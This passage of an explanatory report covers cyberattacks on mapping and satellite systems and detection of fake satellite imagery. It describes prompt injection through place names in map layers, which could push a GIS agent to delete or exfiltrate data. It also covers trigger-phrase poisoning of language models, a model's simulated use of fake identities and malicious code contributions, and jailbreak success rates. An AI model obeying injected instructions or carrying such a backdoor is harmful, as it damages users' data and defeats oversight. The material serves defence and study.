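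Security software on the first GeoServer flagged one of the intruders' tools on 15 July, but the agency's staff missed the alert. They discovered the intrusion on 31 July, three weeks after it began, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server. The web server had no such software. The agency also had no procedure for letting outside experts into its systems, which delayed CISA's investigation. The agency had not broken the rules on updates, because CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws under attack on 15 July and the deadline for installing the fix had not passed when the intruders entered the second server.

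CISA doesn't report that the intruders changed any maps. Their movements suggest they valued the GeoServer mainly as a way into the rest of the network, so an attacker with no interest in geography may still attack a map server.

Attackers can also act in much less than eleven days. GeoServer's developers published two more flaws on 24 November 2026. Early the next morning, the security firm watchTowr saw attackers using flaws in GeoServer against its honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Two GeoServer Flaws* (2026). The attackers were checking which machines were vulnerable, and the article names no victim. Eye Security, which found one of the flaws, showed that an outsider could combine it with others to take over a server. By the end of the month, CISA had listed both flaws as exploited, according to KBY Technologies'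 *GeoServer CVE-2026-129243 and CVE-2026-120705 Exploited*.

Nobody has a firm count of exposed GeoServers. In December 2025, when attackers were exploiting another flaw, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed more than 14,000 GeoServer instances. Shadowserver, a group that monitors the internet for security problems, tracked about 2,400 addresses, according to SC Media's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch GeoServer flaw*. Eye Security counted more than 3,000 in November 2026, many of them belonging to government agencies, according to ThreatRoundup's *GeoServer Flaws Under Attack, and They Chain to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The three groups probably used different methods, and their totals include servers that were already patched.

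### A back door in ArcGIS

ArcGIS, made by Esri, is a GIS that organisations use for city planning, emergency management and disaster recovery. *SOE-phisticated Persistence* (Feminella and Xiang, 2025), a report for the security firm ReliaQuest, describes how intruders turned a legitimate extension on one customer's ArcGIS server into a hidden back door and kept access for more than a year. The victim's backups included a copy of the back door, which let the intruders return after the first clean-up. The victim finally had to rebuild all the affected servers. Esri told the investigators that it knew of no earlier case of this kind. The attack did not affect ArcGIS Online, the version that Esri hosts itself.

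The investigators ruled out a flaw in the product. The intruders had taken over an administrator's account, but the old logs were gone, so nobody knows how they did it. Feminella and Xiang blame a weak password, yet they also think the intruders had reset the password. If so, the weak password came after the break-in and can't explain it.

Feminella and Xiang are highly confident that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible, and moderately confident that it was Flax Typhoon. Some of their evidence is good, such as the group's habit of staying in networks for a year or more. The timing is weaker evidence, because the period they say matches Chinese business hours, midnight to 18:00 UTC, runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and covers three-quarters of the day. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury had already imposed sanctions on a Beijing company it accused of supporting Flax Typhoon.

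### Whether AI played a part

Neither investigation mentions the attackers using AI. The intruders at the federal agency relied on publicly available tools, one of which exploited a flaw from 2016. In the ArcGIS case, Feminella and Xiang describe "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning a person was typing commands. The reports on the November 2026 GeoServer attacks don't mention AI either. No published report appears to document an AI-written attack on a GIS server, a satellite ground station or an image supplier.

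This is weaker evidence of absence than it might seem. Code from a language model looks much like code from a person, and investigators often have little of an attacker's code to study. CISA couldn't recover most of the files on one of the agency's servers. Anthropic could identify the extortion software and the espionage campaign as AI-assisted because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company.

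The AISI results make an AI-run attack on a mapping system plausible. The federal agency was an easier target than the hardened company network simulated in Zero Energy, because it had left a known critical flaw open on two public servers. An attacker would hardly need the strongest model to exploit it.

### Ground stations and shared code

A satellite ground station sends commands to satellites and receives their data. Attackers had interfered with satellite systems before capable language models existed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reported in 2011 that someone had interfered with Landsat 7 and with Terra, one of the two satellites that carry MODIS, in 2007 and 2008. In Terra's case, the responsible party completed every step needed to command the satellite but issued no commands. The commission could not prove who was behind the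 interference. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an attack on the ground network of the communications satellite KA-SAT cut off tens of thousands of internet users across Europe.

Stations use both ordinary office computers and specialised equipment, and results from company networks apply best to the office computers. Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, is more relevant to the specialised equipment because it models an attack on industrial control systems. Epoch AI records that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model tested by then had failed.

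Mapping programs also share a lot of code. Their developers rely on packages, ready-made software for common jobs such as reading map files, and a flaw in a package affects every program that uses the flawed part. One of the flaws that attackers exploited in November 2026 needed fixes in both GeoServer and GeoTools, a package of mapping code that other programs also use. Someone who updates GeoServer may still have the old GeoTools inside another program.

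Someone can also plant a flaw in a package on purpose. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a person or team using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, and had then hidden a back door in it. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the AISI simulations, which included fake identities and malicious contributions, suggests that a model could do at least some of this work. Small geographic packages may have only a few volunteers to check contributions from strangers.

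### GIS assistants that run their own code

A GIS assistant is an agent that answers questions about places. If a planner asks which schools lie within 500 metres of a river, the assistant writes a short program, runs it on the map data and returns a list. This lets people who can't program do work that used to need a specialist, but they usually can't check the code.

Such code can be wrong without crashing. Many map files store positions in degrees, and one degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres. If the program reads a distance of "500" as degrees, it will draw a zone larger than the Earth and put every school inside it. That mistake is obvious, but an outdated file of river courses is harder to notice because the resulting list of schools will look normal.

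An attacker could also try to influence the assistant through its data. Language models process instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a model may follow an instruction hidden in a document, a problem known as prompt injection. In map layers, such instructions could be hidden in place names or contributors' comments. An assistant with permission to delete files or send data elsewhere could do serious damage if it followed them.

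Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, reviewed the research on assistants like these and listed the kind of evidence behind each risk. Their example for the technical risks of language models in GIS is a hypothetical flood-response system that sends help along roads that don't exist. They found some experimental support in a 2023 study of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read pictures. When asked to describe walking routes on street maps, the model invented an incorrect route in each of about 25 trials. Current models are far better, so the study shows what kind of error to look for but not how common it is now.

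### False data without malicious code

False data can do harm even when every program works as its makers intended. For example, a model that classifies satellite images is trained to reduce its average error over all its training examples, so it learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. Deliberately adding bad examples is called data poisoning. If someone mislabels every picture of a rare type of bridge that appears in 1 of every 1,000 images, the model could fail on nearly every bridge of that type. Its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a routine test would miss.

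Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the models were much smaller than today's best, but the finding suggests that a huge training set does not by itself protect a model from a few bad files.

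Synthetic data can cause harm even when nobody intends it. As earlier sections described, scientists use generated images as training data for rare events, which is useful if the images are accurate. Subramanian and Jain warn that synthetic map data can become "fake geography" that misrepresents exactly the rare patterns that matter. A generated image that has lost its label can enter a training collection in the same way as a real one.

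The other way is through planning. Software that finds routes adds up the travel times on each possible road and picks the fastest, and it treats every road and bridge in its data as real. Suppose an ambulance can reach a village in 20 minutes over a bridge or in 35 by a longer road. If the bridge is missing, the driver finds out after 15 minutes, spends 15 returning and then takes the longer road, for a total of 65. If p is the chance that the bridge is missing:

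expected time over the bridge = 20 × (1 − p) + 65 × p

This is less than 35 minutes only if p is below one in three. A planner that treats its map as correct sets p to zero, so it will choose the bridge even if the latest evidence for it is a ten-year-old map or a false report from last night. An automated system can also send a whole convoy the same way before the first driver reports back.

In September 2022 Philip Paxson died after driving off the remains of a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, which had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that its maps had sent him there and that residents had reported the collapse. The case involved old data rather than forgery, but the software would have treated a forged bridge the same way. The fake picture from Lancaster instead made people stop using a sound bridge.

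### Defences

Models that find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Project Glasswing, said it did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks with the newest models. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms may be a big practical gain, because people have to check each report before they fix anything. This could help small geographic projects most, since they can't do much checking by hand.

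The federal agency's trouble began after the flaw was public, when nobody had installed the fix. AI that finds more flaws will lead to more fixes, and attackers can use each fix to learn where to look on servers that don't have it yet. Owners need to install fixes within days or hours, or take a map server offline until they can. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. ReliaQuest argues that automated responses could have cut off the ArcGIS server at the first sign of intruders. That is plausible, but ReliaQuest sells such a service and was describing what its product could have done.

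Limiting permissions reduces the damage when someone gets in. In the ArcGIS case, the compromised service account had administrator rights on its machine, far more than it needed to publish maps. Feminella and Xiang recommend giving each account only the access it needs, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping the administration page off the public internet. Separating the map server from the rest of the network would also have made it less useful as an entry point. Administrators also need to check backups before restoring them.

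The same principle suits GIS assistants. Their code can run in isolation, on a temporary computer that holds a copy of the data and has no passwords or internet connection. If the code deletes everything, only the copy is lost. An assistant that only answers questions needs only permission to read the data, and a person can approve any change to the original. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That is welcome, but denying the assistant permission to delete files works however the model behaves. Isolation won't catch a wrong answer, such as the list based on the outdated river file.

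Companies can also restrict who uses their strongest models and for what. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse harmful requests, and in its tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. About one attempt in twelve still got through. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

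1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts to get past a model's refusals aren't independent. Repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. An intrusion also needs many requests, so an attacker has to get past the refusals repeatedly. These restrictions don't affect open models that people run themselves, and AISLE's result suggests that even small ones can recognise some serious flaws.

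None of these measures detects false data that arrives through normal channels. A digital signature (see the section on watermarks, signatures and labelling laws) can show that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, but not that the bridge exists. To check that, a planner needs to record when and how someone last confirmed each bridge, and to prefer the longer road or send someone to look when the evidence is old. Subramanian and Jain discuss similar measures from IBM, which would trace map data from its source to its disposal, document how models develop and automatically remove outdated inputs. They know of no field test of all these measures together in a working GIS.

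## Software that judges whether a satellite image is real

A planner checking whether a bridge still stands may have only one recent satellite image. A detector can examine that image without a second picture, metadata or the sender's help because it uses only the pixels. In laboratory tests, the best detectors classify almost every satellite image correctly. Their scores fall when a fake comes from an unseen generator, meaning a generative model whose output was not in the detector's training data. They often fall again when the real images come from an unfamiliar source.

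### Twenty-six measurements

One of the first detectors for satellite images came from the team that made the false images of Tacoma. Their paper, *Deep fake geography* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), divides earlier detectors into older ones, for which people choose the image properties to measure, and newer ones, in which a neural network learns what to measure during training. Other researchers had already used 14 general measures of image quality to tell real faces from impostors, and Zhao's team settled on 26 measures for satellite images.

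The 26 features belong to three families. Spatial features describe how pixels differ from their neighbours, which captures texture and the sharpness of edges. Histogram features describe colour, using counts of how many pixels have each level of red, green or blue. A generator that makes vegetation slightly too grey shifts these counts even if every tree looks plausible. Frequency features describe patterns that repeat across the image. A support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples, used the 26 numbers to classify each image as real or fake.

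According to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images*, the tool caught 94% of the fakes. It also flagged several real images as fake, so the 94% does not measure its accuracy. Defense One puts the tool's "overall reliability" at 73% without defining the term.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Geo-DefakeHop*, report how well each family of features worked. They use the F1 score:

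F1 = 2 × (share of fakes caught × share of flags that are correct) / (share of fakes caught + share of flags that are correct)

With all 26 features, the method caught 92% of the fakes and 83% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.87. If the test had equal numbers of real and fake images, as the full collection does, about 19% of the real ones were wrongly flagged. Histogram features alone had an F1 of 0.79, and spatial features 0.76. Frequency features alone caught every fake, but only 49% of their flags were correct, so the software flagged nearly everything. Their F1 of 0.66 was no better than flagging every image, which gives about 0.67 in an even mix.

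Chen and colleagues then made fakes with two newer GANs and retrained the 26-feature method on each set. Its F1 score fell to 0.70, barely above the score from labelling every image fake. The method could detect the older GAN's images by their colour and texture, but the newer GANs reproduced both so closely that little difference remained.

### Patterns in the frequency domain

Zhao's frequency features were weak, but other researchers have got much more out of the same kind of clue. A mathematical tool called the Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, it computes:

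strength of wave (u, v) = | sum over all pixels of: pixel value × e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H)) |

x and y give the pixel's position, and u and v are the number of times the wave repeats across and down the image. In an image 256 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels across fits 32 times, so it produces a high value at u = 32. Low frequencies represent broad shapes such as fields and coastlines, and high frequencies represent edges and fine texture.

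Generators leave traces at high frequencies because most of them work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it. The simplest way to double the length of a row is to repeat each value, so that 3, 7, 4 becomes 3, 3, 7, 7, 4, 4. The differences between neighbours are then 0, 4, 0, −3, 0, and a camera doesn't produce this regular pattern of zeros. Real generators smooth the enlarged grid with trained filters, which weakens the pattern but often doesn't remove it.

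Geo-DefakeHop, a detector by Chen and colleagues, relies on the assumption that GANs reproduce broad shapes well and fine detail badly. People are poor at judging very fine detail, so an image can have errors there and still look right. The software divides a 256-by-256-pixel tile into 256 small blocks and passes filters two to four pixels wide over them. It keeps only the filters whose output best separates real from fake. One version has only 827 adjustable numbers but classified every test image from Zhao's collection correctly. A larger version scored above 0.99 on the fakes from the newer GANs.

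This success depended on the type of generator. In *SFNet*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Geo-DefakeHop on Beijing-style fakes from Zhao's GAN and tested it on Seattle-style fakes from the same GAN, and it made no errors. When they trained it on Stable Diffusion fakes based on one German town and tested it on fakes based on another, it classified only 70% correctly, because a diffusion model leaves different traces than a GAN does.

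SFNet detects fake satellite images by combining spatial and frequency features. One branch applies a single layer of filters to the image itself. The other runs a Fourier transform and discards the broad waves, which in an image 256 pixels wide are those that repeat fewer than 64 times in each direction. It then analyses the strength of the remaining waves and the position of their crests separately. Further layers convert the two sets of features into a common form, add them together and give more weight to the most useful parts of the image.

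On a collection of 4,742 images that includes pasted objects and diffusion-model output, SFNet classified 81.8% correctly, compared with 66.6% for Geo-DefakeHop. It reached 78.6% with only its spatial branch and 79.7% with only its frequency branch. On the German towns it classified 81.6% correctly, compared with 80.8% for a method that uses only frequency information. SFNet's gains over the single-branch versions and the frequency method were modest, and it still misclassified nearly one image in five on both datasets.

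Qi and colleagues give a good reason why it is hard to tell whether a satellite image is real. Detectors for ordinary photographs treat local distortion, blur and noise as signs that an image is fake, but genuine satellite images have all of these. Orthorectification, which moves each pixel to its proper place on a map, can bend roofs and roads. Haze and distance blur the ground. A detector that uses clues suited to portraits can therefore flag a genuine image of a hilly town as fake.

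### Features from large pretrained models

A third source of clues is a vision model that engineers have already trained on a huge number of pictures for some other purpose. Such a model turns any image into a long list of numbers, called features, that summarises its content and appearance. Engineers can freeze the model, meaning they leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on top:

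score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the detector flags an image whose score is above a threshold. With so few adjustable numbers, the classifier is less able to memorise quirks of the training images.

*Deepfake Geography* used this approach to compare two designs. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and combines the local details they detect. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and computes how each relates to every other. This should help it detect that the same clump of forest appears twice, or that a river stops at one edge of a town and resumes in the wrong place. The transformer classified 95.11% of the test images correctly and the convolutional network 87.02%. The convolutional network wrongly labeled as fake some genuine images of deserts and cloudy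 ocean, as well as some noisy images, which gave it few usable details.

The gap probably has more to do with the frozen layers than with the two designs. In *RSFAKE-1M*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of convolutional network, ResNet-50, and don't mention freezing any of it. When they trained it on either of the two collections that *Deepfake Geography* had combined, it classified every test image from that collection correctly. The 95% comes from test images drawn from the same mix as the training images, so it doesn't support *Deepfake Geography*'s claim that the transformer copes better with unfamiliar material.

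The choice of pretrained model strongly affects how well a detector works on new image collections. Arndt and colleagues trained one simple classifier on features from CLIP, which learnt by matching pictures with their captions, and another on features from DINOv3, which learnt from pictures alone. Both were trained on images from the team's GDD collection and tested on three other collections. The CLIP version, a detector called UnivFD, averaged 0.54, where guessing scores 0.50, while the DINOv3 version averaged 0.81. The researchers suspect that matching captions teaches a model what an image contains but not its fine details.

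A version of DINOv3 trained on 493 million satellite images was expected to do better still, but a version trained on about 1.7 billion general pictures from the web scored higher on unfamiliar sources, 0.82 to 0.77. The variety of the training images seems to have mattered more than their subject.

### A tight boundary around real images

Most detectors learn the traces of the fakes they trained on and label everything else real. *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure on a set of ordinary AI-generated pictures that had fooled people. After training on images from a single GAN, AIDE, a detector that combines CLIP features with frequency clues, correctly identified 98% of the real pictures but only 5% of the fakes.

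SimLBR reverses the priority. Its makers want the detector to learn what real images look like and to flag anything else. During training, the software takes the DINOv3 features of a real image and mixes in some from a fake one:

blended features = α × real features + (1 − α) × fake features

It gives the real image a random weight α between 0.5 and 0.8, so the real image always supplies at least half of the blend, and it labels the blend as fake.

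For example, suppose real images score about 0.2 on a single feature and the training fakes about 1.0. An ordinary detector can put its boundary anywhere in between, say at 0.6, and a fake from a new generator that scores 0.5 would then pass as real. With blending, the training set also contains fakes at 0.6 (for α = 0.5) and as low as 0.36 (for α = 0.8). The boundary then has to move below 0.36, close to the real images, so the detector catches the new fake at 0.5.

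Once the features have been computed, training SimLBR takes about three minutes on one processor. When trained the same way as AIDE, it caught 76% of the deceptive fakes and correctly identified 91% of the real pictures. Dhakal and colleagues also trained it on satellite images from one family of diffusion models and tested it on all ten generators in Tan's collection. Blending raised the share of fakes caught from 48% to 79%, while the share of real images correctly identified stayed at about 99%.

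The method assumes that real images change little over time. Dhakal and colleagues accept that cameras improve but consider the effect minor. The assumption is doubtful for satellite images because suppliers launch new sensors and change how they process images, as ESA did in January 2022. A tight boundary drawn around existing real images may therefore exclude later ones.

### Four collections of real and fake images

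Detectors can only be as good as the examples they learn from. For satellite images, researchers mainly use four collections: FSI from Zhao, DM-AER from the company DeepMedia (2022), RSFAKE-1M from Tan and colleagues, and GDD from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. GDD also has separate images for testing software that marks altered pixels, which the next section covers.

| Collection | Real images | Fake images | Source of the fakes | Source of the real images |
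|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSI | 4,032 | 4,032 | one GAN | Google Earth |
| DM-AER | 119,381 | 999,984 | one GAN | one collection |
| RSFAKE-1M | 500,000 | 500,000 | ten diffusion models | one collection |
| GDD (detection part) | 8,500 | 7,500 | seven diffusion models and one GAN | six collections |

The counts for DM-AER are Tan and colleagues'. Arndt and colleagues list 140,000 real images and a million fakes. Either way, the imbalance makes plain accuracy misleading. Software that called every image in DM-AER fake would be right 89% of the time, and software that called every image real would be right 10.7% of the time. Geo-DefakeHop, after training on FSI, scored 10.66% on DM-AER, which suggests that it cleared practically everything. Balanced accuracy removes the distortion:

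balanced accuracy = (share of real images cleared + share of fakes caught) / 2

Both of the useless programs now score 0.50, the same as guessing.

RSFAKE-1M was an attempt to make a better collection. Tan and colleagues started with 10 million images and captions and kept the 450,000 pairs that matched best. They used these pairs to guide nine of the ten generators, while the tenth worked from maps of central Scotland. Each generator made 50,000 fakes. Existing detectors did badly on the collection, with accuracies from 50% to 61%.

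Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on each collection in turn and measured their balanced accuracy on the other three.

| Trained on | Average of five detectors on the other collections | Best detector on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| FSI | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DM-AER | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| RSFAKE-1M | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GDD | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Most detectors scored 0.90 or more on the collection they were trained on. In an extreme case, AIDE scored 1.00 on FSI after training on it, but 0.61 on DM-AER, 0.48 on GDD and 0.41 on RSFAKE-1M. Training on GDD gave the best results on unfamiliar collections, although its training set has just 10,000 images, compared with 600,000 for RSFAKE-1M.

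### Why a million fakes can teach so little

Fakes from a single generator all carry the same traces. A detector can learn those traces from the first few thousand images, and training on more adds little. Tan and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of their ten generators. The one trained on GeoSynth's text-guided fakes correctly classified 99.99% of similar images and 99.7% of those from a closely related version. On images from the other eight generators, it scored between 50% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

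Images from ten generators are better than images from one, but the generators in RSFAKE-1M are related. According to Arndt and colleagues, they started from versions of Stable Diffusion and were trained further on overhead images. Adding more images of the same kind helps only a little. When Tan and colleagues used all of their training images instead of a tenth, accuracy on DM-AER rose by less than ten percentage points, to 83%, and labelling every image fake would have been more accurate.

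The real images in a collection matter as much as the fake ones. If all the real images come from one source and the fakes from another, a detector can succeed by learning the difference between the sources. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, call such differences shortcuts and list subject matter, image size and file format among them. For example, if every real image is a JPEG and no fake is, the software may only learn to recognise JPEG compression.

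Tan and colleagues cropped their real images to the same mix of sizes as the fakes, so that a detector couldn't use size to tell them apart. They didn't match the subjects, however, because the real images came from a different collection from the one that supplied the captions. This makes one of their results hard to interpret. A detector trained on fakes from RSPaint, the inpainting model, averaged 91% across all ten generators, more than any other detector. RSPaint starts with a real image, so the detector may have had to find traces of the model because it couldn't rely on the scenery. But it may also have learnt to tell one collection of real images from the other.

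One remedy is to make each fake from a real image in the training set, by compressing it with a generator and then reconstructing it. The two versions then have the same subject, size and format, and differ only in the generator's traces. Li and colleagues found this too one-sided, because every fake shows traces of the same process. They added a second process based on a GAN, trained a separate detector on each kind of fake and combined the two detectors. They tested this on ordinary images. Satellite images would be a harder test because of their unusual processing.

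GDD gets its variety more simply, by combining real training images from three collections with fakes from five generators. The files also come from different cameras and in different formats. A detector trained on the blurred, repetitive fakes in older collections can learn to recognise poor quality, which fakes from better generators don't have.

The comparison somewhat favors GDD, because two of its three sources of real training images also supply the real halves of DM-AER and RSFAKE-1M, and one of those two consists of images from Google Earth, like FSI. Training on GDD therefore included real images much like those in the tests. This supports the case for varied real images, but a detector trained on GDD would probably score below 0.86 on images from an entirely new source.

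### What happens with unfamiliar images

Arndt and colleagues designed three tests to separate these effects. In the first, the real images come from the same collections as in training and the fakes from the same generators. In the second, the fakes come from three new generators. In the third, the real images also come from three new collections, one of which consists of aerial photographs. Each test has equal numbers of real and fake images, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

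| Detector | Familiar images | New generators | New generators and new real sources | Real images cleared in the last test | Fakes caught in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 82% | 79% |
| DINOv3 classifier | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 93% | 72% |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 79% | 78% |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 54% | 83% |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 68% | 72% |

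AIDE's score fell twice, for different reasons. When tested on new generators, it caught 79% of fakes, down from 99%, but still correctly identified 98% of real images. The last test used the same three generators, and AIDE caught the same share of fakes. Its score fell further, from 0.89 to 0.81, only because it wrongly flagged 18% of real images from collections it wasn't trained on.

As its makers' assumption implied, SimLBR was worse at recognizing real images from new collections. It cleared 92% of the real images from familiar collections and 79% of those from new ones. A version based on the DINOv3 model trained on satellite images fell from 95% to 45%, so it flagged more than half of the real images from new collections as fake. Three of the researchers behind GDD also helped develop SimLBR, so they were unusually candid in reporting these results.

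Detection rates also varied widely between generators. The DINOv3 classifier caught 97% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87% of those from GeoSynth, but only 30% of those from RSPaint. Some Stable Diffusion images were easy to detect because they were symmetrical about the centre or had tiny buildings in a regular grid. RSPaint's images start from a genuine scene and keep much of its realism. The forger of the Bahrain picture also started from a genuine image, so the 30% rate for RSPaint may be a better guide to such forgeries than the 72% average.

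False alarms were also concentrated in particular groups of images. Four of the five detectors did worst on genuine images from a collection called OrbitalNet, where Co-Spy wrongly flagged 272 of 333. The fifth, SimLBR, did worst on a collection called DOTA. The hardest OrbitalNet images showed cloud or land without buildings or trees, or had very low contrast. *Deepfake Geography* had found similar errors with deserts and cloudy ocean. Raising the contrast before testing reduced AIDE's false alarms on OrbitalNet from 100 to 81 and SimLBR's from 87 to 63, but increased those of the DINOv3 classifier, which had the fewest, from 40 to 44.

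### Compression, blur and shrinking

Few images reach a newsroom in their original form. Saving an image as a JPEG discards some fine variation to make the file smaller, and a website may also shrink the image. Both remove high frequencies, where many generators leave traces. For example, shrinking an image to a quarter of its width erases any pattern that repeats every two pixels, because each new pixel spans four old ones.

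Tan and colleagues tested how image damage affects a detector trained on RSFAKE-1M, which correctly classified 99.9% of undamaged images. Shrinking the images to 128 by 128 pixels lowered its accuracy to roughly 50% to 70%, depending on how much training data it had seen. Blurring them lowered it to roughly 55% to 75%. Accuracy stayed above 99% after moderate JPEG compression.

That last result is surprising, because compression makes other detectors much less accurate. On ordinary pictures from 16 generators, Dhakal and colleagues found that AIDE's accuracy fell from 93% to 76% after the lightest compression they tried, and to 70% after the heaviest. SimLBR's accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and then to 73%. Blur affected SimLBR less, leaving it 86% accurate at the strongest setting. Tan's detector may have relied on coarse differences between its two sources of images, which compression doesn't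 remove. In that case, its robustness would not carry over to other collections.

Chen and colleagues reported F1 scores of about 0.98 for compressed satellite images and 0.99 for images shrunk to a quarter of their width. But they applied the same damage to the training images, so their detector learnt what damaged fakes look like. This is sensible when the damage is predictable, but an image that has been through a messaging app, a screenshot and a second upload is damaged in ways that nobody can reproduce in training. Forgers can also shrink or blur their own images, which viewers won't find suspicious in a satellite image.

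### When most images are real

Laboratory tests usually contain as many fakes as real images. In practice fakes are often rare, and then most of the images that even a good detector flags are real. On unfamiliar images, the DINOv3 classifier caught 72% of the fakes and cleared 93% of the real images. If an agency ran it on 10,000 satellite images, of which 100 were fake, at those rates it would flag about 72 fakes and 693 real images.

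It flags 72 of the fakes and misses 28. It also flags 7% of the 9,900 real images, which is 693. Of its 765 alarms, 72 are right, or about 9%. The general rule is:

share of alarms that are right = (f × c) / (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

For a detector that catches 72% of fake images and wrongly flags 7% of real ones, the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common fakes are. If one image in ten is fake, 53% of the alarms are right, compared with 91% if half are fake, as in the laboratory.

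An alarm from this detector is therefore a poor reason to call an image fake in public. It multiplies the odds that the image is fake by 0.72 / 0.07, or about 10, but an image that an editor had no other reason to doubt would probably still be genuine. If the editor already had doubts, because the source was an anonymous account or the damage didn't match other reports, the alarm would be a good reason to look further.

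Analysts can also use the detector to choose which images to check. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 images takes about 1,670 hours, while checking only the 765 flagged ones takes about 130. The analysts would then miss the 28 fakes among the 9,235 images that the detector clears. An image's chance of being fake drops from 1% to 0.3% once the detector clears it, which doesn't prove that it is authentic. If the fakes resembled RSPaint's, the detector would miss 70 of the 100.

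If one image in 100 is fake and the detector catches 72% of the fakes, it must correctly label 99.3% of real images as real for half of its alarms to be right. The DINOv3 classifier correctly labeled 99.4% of the real aerial photographs in GDD's last test and 88% of the real OrbitalNet images, so the false-alarm rate depends on where the images come from. A company that checks images from its own satellites can run the detector on thousands of genuine images from its archive, measure the false-alarm rate and adjust the threshold. A newsroom that receives screenshots from strangers can't do this, because it doesn't know which camera took the picture or how the file has been changed since.

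## Software that finds the altered part of a real image

Localisation software marks the altered pixels in an image, so people know which building to check. A detector gives the whole image one score, so when it flags an image, the analyst still has to work out which of several hundred objects to doubt. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026) argues that the most dangerous fake may be a mostly genuine image with one small change, such as an extra aircraft on a runway. Small changes are also easy to miss. If software shrinks an image from 4,096 pixels wide to 224 before classifying it, a crater 60 pixels wide ends up about three pixels wide.

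### Copying, splicing and blending

In a copy-move alteration, someone copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image, for example to cover a hangar with nearby grass. In a splice, the pasted part comes from a different image. In inpainting, a generative model makes the new part.

A pasted patch often has a visible seam, because its colour and brightness don't quite match the ground around it. Blending softens the seam with the formula given earlier for inpainting:

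final pixel = α × new pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel

If the original ground has a brightness of 100 and the patch has 160, a hard edge makes the brightness jump by 60 between neighbouring pixels all along the patch's outline. If α instead rises through 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 over five pixels, the brightness goes 100, 115, 130, 145, 160. A farm track or a change of soil can easily produce steps of 15.

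Blending doesn't disguise the middle of the patch, where α is 1 and the pixels keep the noise of their original source. It can also leave a thin strip of smoother noise. Where α is 0.5, the formula averages two unrelated noise patterns, and if both are equally strong, the result has √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 times their strength. Nobody would see this strip, but software might measure it.

### How TruFor makes its map

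Most localisation software compares the parts of an image with each other. Every part of a genuine photograph should carry similar faint traces, because one camera took it and the same programs processed all of it. A pasted part carries traces from its own source. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses these differences to map the likely altered areas in three stages.

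The first stage converts the photograph into a fingerprint, an image of the same size that suppresses the scene and brings out traces of the camera and of later processing. The network behind it learnt from 24,757 unaltered photographs by 1,475 camera models, which the researchers resized, compressed and brightened in 512 different combinations. They cut the photographs into small patches and treated two patches as a match only if they shared a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history. For each patch, training minimises:

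loss = −log(sum of e^(−distance) over matching patches / sum of e^(−distance) over all other patches)

The distance measures how much two patches' fingerprints differ. Suppose a patch is compared with three others, one of which matches it. If the match is at distance 1 and the other two are at distance 3, the loss is about 0.24. If all three are at distance 1, the loss is about 1.10. Training lowers the loss, so it gives matching patches similar fingerprints and non-matching patches different ones, without using any fakes.

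JPEG compression leaves one of the clearest traces, a faint grid, because it processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If a patch is pasted at a random position, its grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the grid around it, and the fingerprint can reveal the misalignment.

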